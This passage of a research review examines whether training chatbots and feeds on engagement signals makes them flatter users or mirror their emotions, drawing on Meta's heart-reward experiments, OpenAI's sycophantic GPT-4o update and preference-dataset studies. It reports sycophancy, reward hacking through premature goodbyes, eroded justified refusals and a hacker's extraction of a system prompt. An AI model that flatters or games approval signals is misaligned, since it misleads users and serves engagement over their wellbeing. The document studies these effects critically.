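The journal's editor, Verma, also raised an ethical objection to the experiment, writing in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent experiment, in which researchers asked people directly about their feelings through short surveys in their X feeds. A browser extension rearranged the feeds of 1,256 Americans during the summer before the 2024 election. A language model flagged posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or hostility to democracy, such as support for political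 violence. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts down for some participants and added them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5.1 points and their sadness 3.7 points lower on a 100-point scale. Those who saw more hostile posts rated their anger 5.1 points and their sadness 4.4 points higher. Calm and excitement didn't change significantly in either case. In a survey afterwards about the week, the differences in emotion were no longer significant, so the effect was probably short-lived.

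Moving hostile posts down had no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reshares, so a feed can apparently be made much less hostile without losing many users. Like and reshare rates did tend to be higher when feeds showed more hostility, and a larger experiment might confirm a small effect.

The longest experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran for six months. It randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings. One ranking promoted compassionate and curious posts and demoted insults and moral outrage, while another added news from credible sources. Together, the alternatives reduced dislike of the other party by 0.027 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing or negative emotions. People shown the alternatives rated their experience of the platforms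 slightly worse, mostly because of two rankings that added news or politically surprising posts.

Feeds could still be harmful even though the study found no effect on mood. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, and each alternative ranking changed just part of what they saw.

Other large experiments measured political attitudes rather than mood, and also found no lasting effects. Stray and colleagues cite tests on Facebook and Instagram that restored chronological order, removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources, none of which changed polarization. A 2026 experiment that switched X users between ranked and chronological feeds didn't change their hostility towards the other party either. By contrast, *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being,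 polarization, sense of belonging* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht, 2024) found that people reported 0.19 standard deviations more outrage when they had been using Twitter. This is a correlation within each person, and upsetting news could explain it by both sending people to Twitter and making them angry.

None of these experiments tested whether feeds show more distressing material to people who are already distressed, which would be the closest equivalent of mirroring. Such a test would need to measure a person's mood and then record what the algorithm showed them. Facebook's researchers did something loosely similar with three dummy accounts that engaged only with recommended content. CBS News reports that the Indian account's feed filled with violent images within three weeks. But a dummy account has no mood, so this shows only that a feed can become more extreme when an account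 follows its recommendations.

### Optimising for return at Pinterest

Some platforms now try to optimise for return visits. At Pinterest, as with chatbots, it is hard to tell what brought someone back, and Wang and colleagues add that such visits are infrequent. Pinterest therefore looks for behaviour within a session that predicts a later return, and rewards that behaviour.

Wang and colleagues looked for such behaviour in people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them then became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. A model used a single day's activity to predict who would. Given one person who did and one who did not, it ranked the pair correctly 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

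Saving images and following one image to related ones predicted regular use, but clicking on many things did not once the researchers controlled for how much each person had been shown. They also found that the median gap before the next visit was 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones.

Pinterest then rewarded a recommendation for the valuable actions that followed it in the same session:

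reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the next action, r₂ the value of the one after that, and so on. The discount γ is at most 1 and reduces the credit for later actions. If γ were 0.9, a save on the tenth step after a recommendation would count 39% as much as a save on the first. A chatbot company could use the same formula to reward a reply for what the user does over the rest of the conversation.

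In live tests lasting three to four weeks, rewards of this kind raised the number of successful sessions by up to 0.36% and weekly users by about 0.1%. A separate penalty for images that people opened and quickly closed initially improved the overall figures, but over a longer period less active users returned less often. Pinterest fixed this by using a shorter cut-off for those users.

These are improvements in predicting return, but Pinterest's measures of success count sessions, time, active users and actions such as saves, not how people felt. The link between long sessions and quick returns is also only a correlation, since keen users tend to do both. If the same measures were applied to a chatbot, a conversation in which someone panicked for an hour at night and came back in the morning still panicking would score well.

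Return visits and wellbeing needn't conflict. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that adding users' survey answers to a ranking can improve retention. But time spent on a platform can also change without a detectable change in wellbeing, as in Stray and colleagues' experiment, where time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day and time on Facebook fell by 0.37.

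### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

A feed can promote only what people have already written, while a chatbot writes new replies. After a user's bad day, a chatbot can write a steady, kind answer, or an outraged one about the user's own manager that no stranger would have posted. Training on reactions could therefore change a chatbot's tone more than ranking changes a feed's, making it either calmer or angrier. Chai's system is closer to a feed, because it drafted several replies and sent the one with the highest predicted engagement.

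The anger in Milli and colleagues' audit was also largely political and often aimed at the other side, whereas a chatbot responds to the user's own mood. The two situations are fairly similar when the user is angry at someone, such as a manager, because a reply that attacks the manager resembles a tweet that attacks the other party. They are much less alike when the user is sad or frightened, and ranking had much smaller effects on sadness and anxiety in the audit. Likes on social media can also be a public show of loyalty, but a heart in a private chat has no audience, so outrage may earn less reward there.

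The gap between what people react to and what they say they want probably exists with dialogue systems too, because it concerns how people respond to text, whoever or whatever wrote it. Objections are probably also counted as approval there, at least when session length is the measure. Brady and colleagues' experiments support the second link of the chain, that training makes rewarded expression more common, but they also show that rewarding a neutral tone makes people more neutral. None of the feed studies establishes the first link, that satisfaction signals favour replies that match a user's mood.

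Piccardi and colleagues offer the most useful evidence for the fourth link. Strangers' posts changed people's anger by about five points in the moment, so text can affect readers' feelings even when it isn't addressed to them. The change had faded by the end of the week. A chatbot replies to the same person many times in one sitting, about that person's own life, so each small effect could build on the last before it fades.

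## Do people give higher ratings to replies that validate their feelings?

The first step in the argument is that upset, angry or excited people give higher ratings to replies that share their feeling. One way to test this is with preference datasets, which record people's choices between replies and which developers use to train reward models. Most researchers who have analysed these datasets looked for agreement with users' claims, which isn't the same as validating users' feelings.

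### Agreement with what users claim

Early evidence suggested that people reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) labelled features of replies in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, and found that people tended to prefer replies that matched their beliefs. They also found that optimising Claude 2 more strongly against a model of human preferences increased some kinds of sycophancy.

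Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined this explanation at Meta with a grader that separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. The grader, a language model, first labels each of the user's claims as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then places the reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Agreement counts as unwarranted only if the reply fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

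A reply may accept an unverifiable claim, such as "My boss yelled at me today", unless the claim shows signs of distorted thinking, such as a belief that large groups are plotting against the user. Sympathy alone doesn't count against a reply. In one of the researchers' examples, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months, the tenant's daughter has fallen ill, and the tenant plans to use multiple accounts to destroy the landlord's ratings. The good reply calls the anger understandable and recommends one honest review, while the sycophantic reply goes along with the plan. The grader matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 test replies. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a reply that the majority didn't.

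Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three datasets. For Chatbot Arena, members of the public compared two chatbots' replies and voted. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. For Community Alignment, a project designed to capture diverse values, annotators in five countries chose among four replies. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

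| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. If the reward difference were the same for every pair, a 59% win rate would correspond to a difference of 0.36 points. In the idealised model of RLHF with β = 2, that difference would raise the share of agreeable replies from 30% to 47%. The 52% win rate in Community Alignment would raise it only to 34%.

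However, much of the preference was for warranted agreement. Preferred replies were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to contain inappropriate agreement in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were also 0.7 to 4.1 points less likely to challenge users who were right, so some of the apparent preference for flattery is a dislike of needless argument.

The datasets differ much more on particular kinds of claim. In the next table, "low openness" means the user was defensive or emotionally charged, wanted validation, or treated the matter as settled.

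| Gap for | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Unverifiable claims, low openness | +5.6% | +17.2% | −1.4% |
| Unverifiable claims, high openness | +8.4% | +5.3% | −0.9% |

Angry users would most want someone to take their side when they make invalid moral or interpersonal claims, since these include unfair judgements of other people. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured the more agreeable reply to such claims, but Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

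Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the way each project collected its ratings may explain the difference. A Chatbot Arena voter may pick the reply they like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more about values. This would fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when people rate replies to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in topics and in which models wrote the replies. Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, so the more agreeable reply may also have come from the better model.

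Nationality doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. American annotators in Community Alignment favoured less agreeable replies by 14.2 points when users made contested claims about themselves, but more agreeable replies by 10.1 points when users made invalid factual claims.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's ratings of an AI's empathy depended on whether they had chosen to talk to an AI. A language model's empathy scores for the replies showed no corresponding difference. Ratings can therefore change with the rater's situation even when the replies are similarly empathetic.

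The low-openness rows come closest to testing for mirroring. In Chatbot Arena, the gap on unverifiable claims was 17.2 points when the user was guarded or upset and 5.3 when the user was open to criticism. HH-RLHF shows a small difference in the opposite direction, but for valid claims the gap was larger at low openness in all three datasets. People who write in a charged or defensive way may reward agreement more. However, the low-openness label combines strong emotion with an obvious wish for validation, so it can't show which matters.

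### Validation of what users feel

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check for four behaviours in the preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. Preferred replies contained significantly more emotional validation, meaning reassurance and empathy, and more indirect language, such as hedged suggestions. They were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions or to suggest only coping strategies that left the situation unchanged.

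This is fairly direct evidence that raters favour validation of feelings, and it suggests that they don't also favour agreement with the user's premises. The effect is probably modest, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that a later version of the study, covering four datasets, also found more social sycophancy in preferred replies, but only slightly more.

*FIGS* (2026), which describes a rival test, criticises Cheng and colleagues for counting validation as a form of sycophancy. It reports that deliberately cold replies passed Cheng and colleagues' test, but most of them failed a separate check for well-judged validation. This criticism matters less here, because a measure of warmth is useful for studying what raters like. The larger problem is that a reply can be warm without mirroring the user's emotions. For example, one reply that Cheng and colleagues class as validating calmly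 tells a worried user that it is "completely understandable to feel anxious" about an unanswered text.

Compassion also seems to matter much less to raters than the quality of the argument. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,394 people from 74 countries rated chatbot replies on a 100-point slider. They used an automatic classifier to estimate the probability that each reply showed qualities such as compassion. A ten-point rise in the probability of compassion was associated with a score about 1.9% higher, compared with 24% for the same rise in reasoning and nuance. PRISM also supplied 946 of Cheng and colleagues' 1,404 requests, so the two studies aren't independent.

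Other work on general-purpose chats had similar results. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) compared Chatbot Arena votes with a language model's judgements of which reply showed more of a given trait. The votes most strongly favoured structured formatting, followed by length, factual correctness, examples and confidence, none of which is an emotional quality. But most people who ask a chatbot for help aren't in distress, so an average over all votes is weak evidence about those who are.

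### What ordinary raters and clinicians notice

*What Users Cannot See* tests whether ordinary people's ratings reflect clinically important differences between replies. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each one three times, once with no special instructions, once told to act as a close friend, and once told to act as a licensed therapist. They developed a nine-item rubric with a clinical psychologist and found that the items fell into three groups.

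| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating emotions, calming the person, affirming their worth |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology, questioning the person's judgement of blame |
| Endorse | Agreeing about blame, treating the person's assumptions about motives or outcomes as facts, amplifying emotion |

For each item, a rater first decides whether the behaviour is present and then rates its strength from 1 to 4. Scores for soothing and endorsing were almost uncorrelated (0.04), so validating a feeling and agreeing with a claim are distinct in actual replies. The friend and therapist personas both soothed more than the default. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist endorsed less and reframed more. These differences were modest, at 0.08 to 0.22 standard deviations from the default.

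Two annotators from a university counselling programme then rated 60 replies. They agreed well about soothing but only moderately about endorsement (kappa 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In a separate study, 94 American adults each read one post and its three replies, without knowing that a language model had written the replies. They filled in a simplified rubric and rated how helpful and desirable each reply was.

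About three people rated each reply. A majority of them identified 86% of the soothing behaviours that both trained annotators had marked, but only 60% (18 of 30) of the endorsing ones. With so few endorsing cases, the true figure could plausibly lie between 42% and 75%. On a scale from 0 to 4, average helpfulness was 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default, and the differences were not significant.

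User ratings and trained judgement therefore differ on endorsement. The ordinary raters neither rewarded nor penalised the friend's extra endorsement. Training a chatbot on ratings like these would do little to increase or decrease how much it endorses users' views, and a company could release a more endorsing chatbot without seeing any change in its scores.

The result is weaker evidence about amplified emotion. Amplification appeared in 18.6% of replies to the full set of posts, and about equally often with the friend and the therapist, so comparing their ratings can't show whether people like it. The raters were also reading about strangers' troubles rather than their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a study showing that people who seek advice about their own relationships can prefer and trust sycophantic answers.

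### Validation without user ratings

Chatbots can become more validating for reasons other than raters' preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced three small open models through each stage of training, using a later version of Cheng and colleagues' test. The average social sycophancy score rose by 27 to 35 percentage points between the end of pretraining and the end of imitation training, in which a model learns from example answers. Emotional validation was among the behaviours that rose sharply during imitation training in all three models. Preference training then changed the average score by −2.4 to +4.0 points.

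Raters may still have influenced the models indirectly. Yang and colleagues note that stronger models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote many of the example answers. The preferred replies in the three models' preference data also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. So a preference for sycophantic replies can exist in the data without being the main reason a particular model is so validating.

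Written instructions to an automated judge can also increase agreement. In their second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with another language model scoring its replies. They deliberately picked 20 values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote a scoring rubric for each value, following instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. Each value also had a second rubric that prioritised its opposite, usually honesty or accuracy.

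After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the value-based rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for the paired rubrics. The difference grew steadily from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at step 1,000, and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. A model trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately in 37.9% of replies, so about two points of the difference came from emphasising the values and one from emphasising their opposites.

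Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 5.98 points. Its rubric rewarded replies that validate the user's views and penalised those that challenge them. The empathy rubric, which mainly concerned feelings, was not among the five with the largest effects. This again suggests that agreeing with a user's views and validating their feelings are separable, although a rubric can easily conflate them.

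When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. One that increased it was context-awareness, whose rubric gave higher scores to replies adapted to the user's emotional state and worldview. These experiments support the second link, that training strengthens whatever earns a high score, but they don't test the first, because no person rated the replies.

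Bhattacharjee and colleagues' third experiment tested 14 models, without training them, on 3,298 messages written to elicit endorsement of a doubtful claim. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the invented user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long, unrelated science conversation separated the user's profile from the message, agreement was only 2.42 points higher than with no added context.

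A chatbot that remembers its users may therefore agree with them more even if its reward stays the same. The researchers expect smaller effects in ordinary use, because real users reveal information about themselves less neatly than invented users do.

### How to test for a preference for matching moods

None of these datasets measures whether raters prefer replies that match negative emotion. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.017 between a reply's sentiment and whether people chose it, but this result concerns average tone and is compatible with a strong preference for mirroring.

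To see why, let u be the user's distress, and let a₁ and a₂ be the distress expressed in two replies. A simple model of the choice is

log-odds of choosing the first reply = (α + γ·u)·(a₁ − a₂)

Here α is the general preference for a distressed tone, which is negative if people usually prefer cheerfulness, and γ is how much that preference changes with the user's own distress. Suppose α is −0.4, γ is 0.8, and one reply expresses one unit more distress than the other. A calm user (u = 0) picks the more distressed reply 40% of the time, and an upset user (u = 1) picks it 60% of the time. If there are equal numbers of calm and upset users, they pick each reply equally often overall, but a reward model that learned these choices would still favour mirroring. Testing the first link requires estimating γ, but most published analyses report something closer to an average over all users.

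Kyrychenko and colleagues come closest to an estimate. They studied toxicity, which they define as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. Toxic replies scored lower on average in PRISM, but people whose own messages were toxic rated them higher than other people did. That corresponds to a positive γ for hostility, though people can be rude without being angry. It doesn't show that frightened or sad people prefer replies that express the same emotion.

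Some materials for a better test already exist. The benchmark *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) includes two contrasting replies to someone whose boyfriend has cancelled a long-planned date. One tells her not to be too disappointed and suggests a new hobby, while the other compares the feeling to a balloon deflating. But the benchmark's scoring rules are based on the assumption that the second reply is better, and the replies differ in advice as well as mood.

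*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 2,800 pairs of replies from emotional-support conversations. Three annotators judged each pair, but they were not the people seeking support. The researchers labelled the support strategy only in the preferred replies, so the labels can't show how those replies differed from the rejected ones.

In a direct test, calm, happy, angry, frightened and sad people would rate how pleasant and how activated they felt, then write about something in their own lives. Each person would choose between replies with the same length, advice and position on their claims, but with an emotional tone weaker than, equal to or stronger than their own. If people preferred equal replies to weaker ones, and this preference grew with their distress, that would be evidence for mirroring. A preference for stronger replies would be evidence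 for overshoot. Researchers would have to analyse anger separately from fear and sadness. They could also ask everyone to choose again the next day, to see whether their preferences lasted after the feeling had passed.

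## What happened when chatbots were trained on real users' reactions?

Several companies have trained or selected chatbots using people's reactions during their conversations. Meta trained on heart reactions, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to ChatGPT's training, and Chai sent whichever draft reply seemed most likely to keep its users writing. Meta's study is the most informative of the three because it compared versions of a chatbot that differed only in the reward and described how their tone changed.

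### Meta's three versions

Han and colleagues trained three versions of the same Llama 3 model, called baseline, moderate and aggressive, that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

The reward model that predicted hearts took as input up to ten turns of the conversation as well as the reply, so it could in principle learn that happy and unhappy users give hearts to different tones. Because hearts are so rare, the researchers raised the share of training examples with hearts to 10%, or about 100,000 of the million replies. When they tested the reward model on later conversations, it scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

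During reinforcement learning, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and the researchers used the highest-scoring one to update it. They used separate sets of prompts for hearts, helpfulness and safety. They scored replies to ordinary users' messages with the heart reward but not with the helpfulness reward.

Meta then assigned real users at random to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

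| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. The 95% confidence intervals run from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million for the moderate version, and from 187 to 374 for the aggressive one. These intervals are probably too narrow because they are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but Meta randomised users rather than prompts, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. The moderate version's gain is therefore uncertain, but the aggressive version's is probably real.

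Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. Under the usual formula for converting scores into preference rates, the aggressive version's loss of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time.

### Cheerful replies and early goodbyes

The clearest change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and a sentiment classifier rated them as more positive. Their length hardly changed, so users weren't simply rewarding longer answers. Among the most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

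People who ask for relationship support are often upset, so mirroring should be easier to find there than in requests for recipes. Han and colleagues didn't report tone separately for happy and unhappy users, but they give one example of each. In the unhappy example, a user tells the chatbot that their day is going badly. The baseline's reply and the higher-scoring reply both open with sympathy and an offer to listen. The baseline then asks what is on the user's mind, while the higher-scoring reply instead says that "tough times are temporary" and offers a list of resources. The researchers explain that users are more likely to give a heart when a reply offers resources and doesn't ask a follow-up question.

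The higher-scoring reply is more reassuring than the baseline, but it doesn't mirror the user's sadness any more closely. It also brings the conversation closer to an end, so someone who wanted to talk would have got more from the baseline's question.

In another reply that the reward model scored highly, the chatbot uses street slang, apparently to suit the user, and urges them to leave "the thug life" behind. A chatbot can evidently match a user's style while trying to lift their mood, so a test that measured only similarity of style would wrongly classify this reply as emotional mirroring.

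The goodbyes were a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns a shortcut to a high score. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely to have one as the average reply. Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline. One high-scoring reply to a greeting was that it had been nice chatting. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn.

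However, the goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. If replies containing "bye" were also twice as likely to get a heart in the live test, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would have raised the total number of hearts by about 2%. The other 26 points of the increase must have come mostly from something else, most likely the warmer tone and perhaps also farewells that don't use the word "bye".

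This is good evidence of positivity drift. The chatbot's usual tone (b in the earlier equations) became more cheerful. The study doesn't show whether g, which measures how closely the chatbot's tone follows the user's, went up or down.

The heart reward also discouraged the chatbot from refusing requests. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals. Removing suspect examples from its training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

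Even so, it predicted hearts very well. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier chatbots, none of them trained directly for hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. A company could therefore make its chatbot more cheerful by releasing whichever candidate scored best, without using hearts in training. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to screen releases, but only alongside other checks, because on its own it would put too much weight on "a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone".

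Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, but that correlation is weak evidence of how the live test affected retention. The aggressive version raised hearts by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, an increase of that size would raise their odds of staying by only about 0.02%. The early goodbyes could easily reduce retention by more than that. Han and colleagues suspect that these goodbyes increase short-term approval but reduce long-term engagement, though they give no retention figures for the three versions.

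### What went into the GPT-4o update

The evidence about OpenAI's April 2025 update consists of the company's account of its mistake and journalists' interviews with its staff. Nobody has published a controlled comparison like Meta's.

In its longer post-mortem, OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, improved memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

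A small change in the balance between two rewards can reverse what training encourages. In an invented example, a reply that agrees with the user's mistaken view scores 0.5 lower than a correction on the primary reward, but 1 higher on predicted thumbs. The agreeing reply's total reward is 0.2 lower than the correction's if thumbs have a weight of 0.3, but 0.2 higher if the weight is 0.7. In the idealised model of RLHF with β = 2, the share of agreeing replies would fall from 30% to 22% with the lower weight and rise from 30% to 39% with the higher one. OpenAI has not said what weights it used.

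OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much attention to short-term feedback. The later post-mortem is more cautious, saying that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

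Other accounts are more definite. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI attributed the problem to overtraining on users' thumbs ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with colleagues at the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, write that teams at the company traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. That may well be right, but the size of the effect is unknown. Measuring it would require comparing the released model with one trained identically except without the thumbs reward, and the post-mortem doesn't mention such a model.

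The developer's instructions are another, much simpler explanation for any mirroring. ChatGPT, like most chatbots, receives these instructions before each conversation in a system prompt. Fortune (2025) reports that a copy extracted by an outside hacker included an instruction to match the user's vibe and tone. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites OpenAI staff who also said that the system prompt had unintended effects. A model that follows such an instruction will mirror users whether or not they have ever rated its responses.

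The order of events gives this explanation some support. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to mitigate "much of the negative impact quickly", according to its post-mortem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model. If new instructions could undo much of the behaviour, the old ones may have caused some of it. But instructions can also suppress behaviour learned in training, so the quick repair doesn't establish that the old instructions were a cause.

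Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff called the April version HH and the March version GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The reward added in April can't have caused GG's sycophancy, so at most it explains why HH was worse.

### Millions of choices a day

GG's behaviour could still have come from users' reactions, because OpenAI was already training on them in other ways. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies to the same message and asks which is better. According to the *Wall Street Journal* article "Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google", this happened millions of times a day, and users' choices were a large part of GPT-4o's training. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

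According to the article, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals were not much better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests. If users still clearly preferred these versions, they were probably responding to something other than ability, such as the style of the replies. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, even though some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

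A user's choice between two replies is much better evidence about mirroring than a heart or thumb rating on a single reply. The same person sees both replies in the same mood, so a good mood can't make one look better than the other.

Han and colleagues tested whether labels on single replies are good enough to train a reward model. They took a public dataset of paired choices, removed one reply at random from each pair and trained a model on what was left. It was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. But every label originally came from a comparison between two replies, so the test left out the problem that matters most here, which is that live users click more or less often depending on how they already feel.

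OpenAI's comparisons could show whether upset users prefer replies that sound more upset, which the public preference datasets do not show. OpenAI has not published an analysis of this.

### Why OpenAI released the update

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI picked HH. Engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users. Four employees said that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

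Daily return thus appears as a reason for release, not as a reward in training. OpenAI's own post-mortem mentions "usage patterns" but not daily return. The company's interest in this measure was fairly new. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and that this was controversial at the time.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

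The OpenAI post-mortem confirms that some expert testers found the model slightly off, although some of them were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its research on mirroring and emotional reliance was not yet part of its pre-release checks. The company gave more weight to good results from users than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

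By that weekend, many users were complaining. Several explanations could reconcile their reaction with the A/B tests. Users may enjoy flattery at first but tire of it after many replies. The complaints may also have come from a vocal minority, while most people liked the new version or didn't notice. OpenAI's first explanation was that the feedback was short-term, but this doesn't fit well with the employees' account, in which daily return, a slower signal than a click, also favoured HH. A test lasting days may end before people get tired of a chatbot.

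The public examples from that week are mostly of flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", which the chatbot said had potential. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* quotes a user who asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live. The chatbot replied that they might be closer to that than they realised. Both are clear cases of sycophancy, and neither user was upset.

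The evidence that the update also fed negative feelings is OpenAI's own statement. It deserves some weight because it was embarrassing to the company, and OpenAI could examine far more conversations than any outsider. But OpenAI gave no figures or examples of these effects. Its phrase "fueling anger" suggests escalation, while "reinforcing negative emotions" might mean only that the chatbot agreed with people who felt bad. Without measurements of users' feelings over a conversation, it is impossible to tell how often or how strongly either happened.

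### What came out afterwards

GPT-4o remained popular after OpenAI withdrew the update. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, says that the model got credit for large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025, and that it often formed emotional bonds with people by mirroring and encouraging them. OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after protests. The company retired it on February 13, 2026, officially because few people still used it (only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users on a given day). OpenAI officials had also said in internal meetings that they struggled to contain its potential for harm.

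GPT-4o also introduced new abilities, and ChatGPT was growing quickly anyway, so mirroring may not be why people came back. The protests are somewhat better evidence that people valued GPT-4o's manner, since some still wanted it when they had a newer model. The new default, GPT-5, was less validating, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users found it colder and felt as if they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Turley told all employees that this safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

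If that diagnosis was right, the steadier model would have scored worse on return visits. But Turley was writing about a whole product under heavy competition, and the reporting doesn't compare how often upset users of the two models returned.

Legal cases may make more of OpenAI's data public. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) reports that a coalition of states subpoenaed the company in June for documents on user engagement and retention, among other subjects. In October, eight states filed separate lawsuits. According to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged users to trust it and use it for longer. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and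 lied to adults*, connects these cases to the states' earlier action against social media, in which Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

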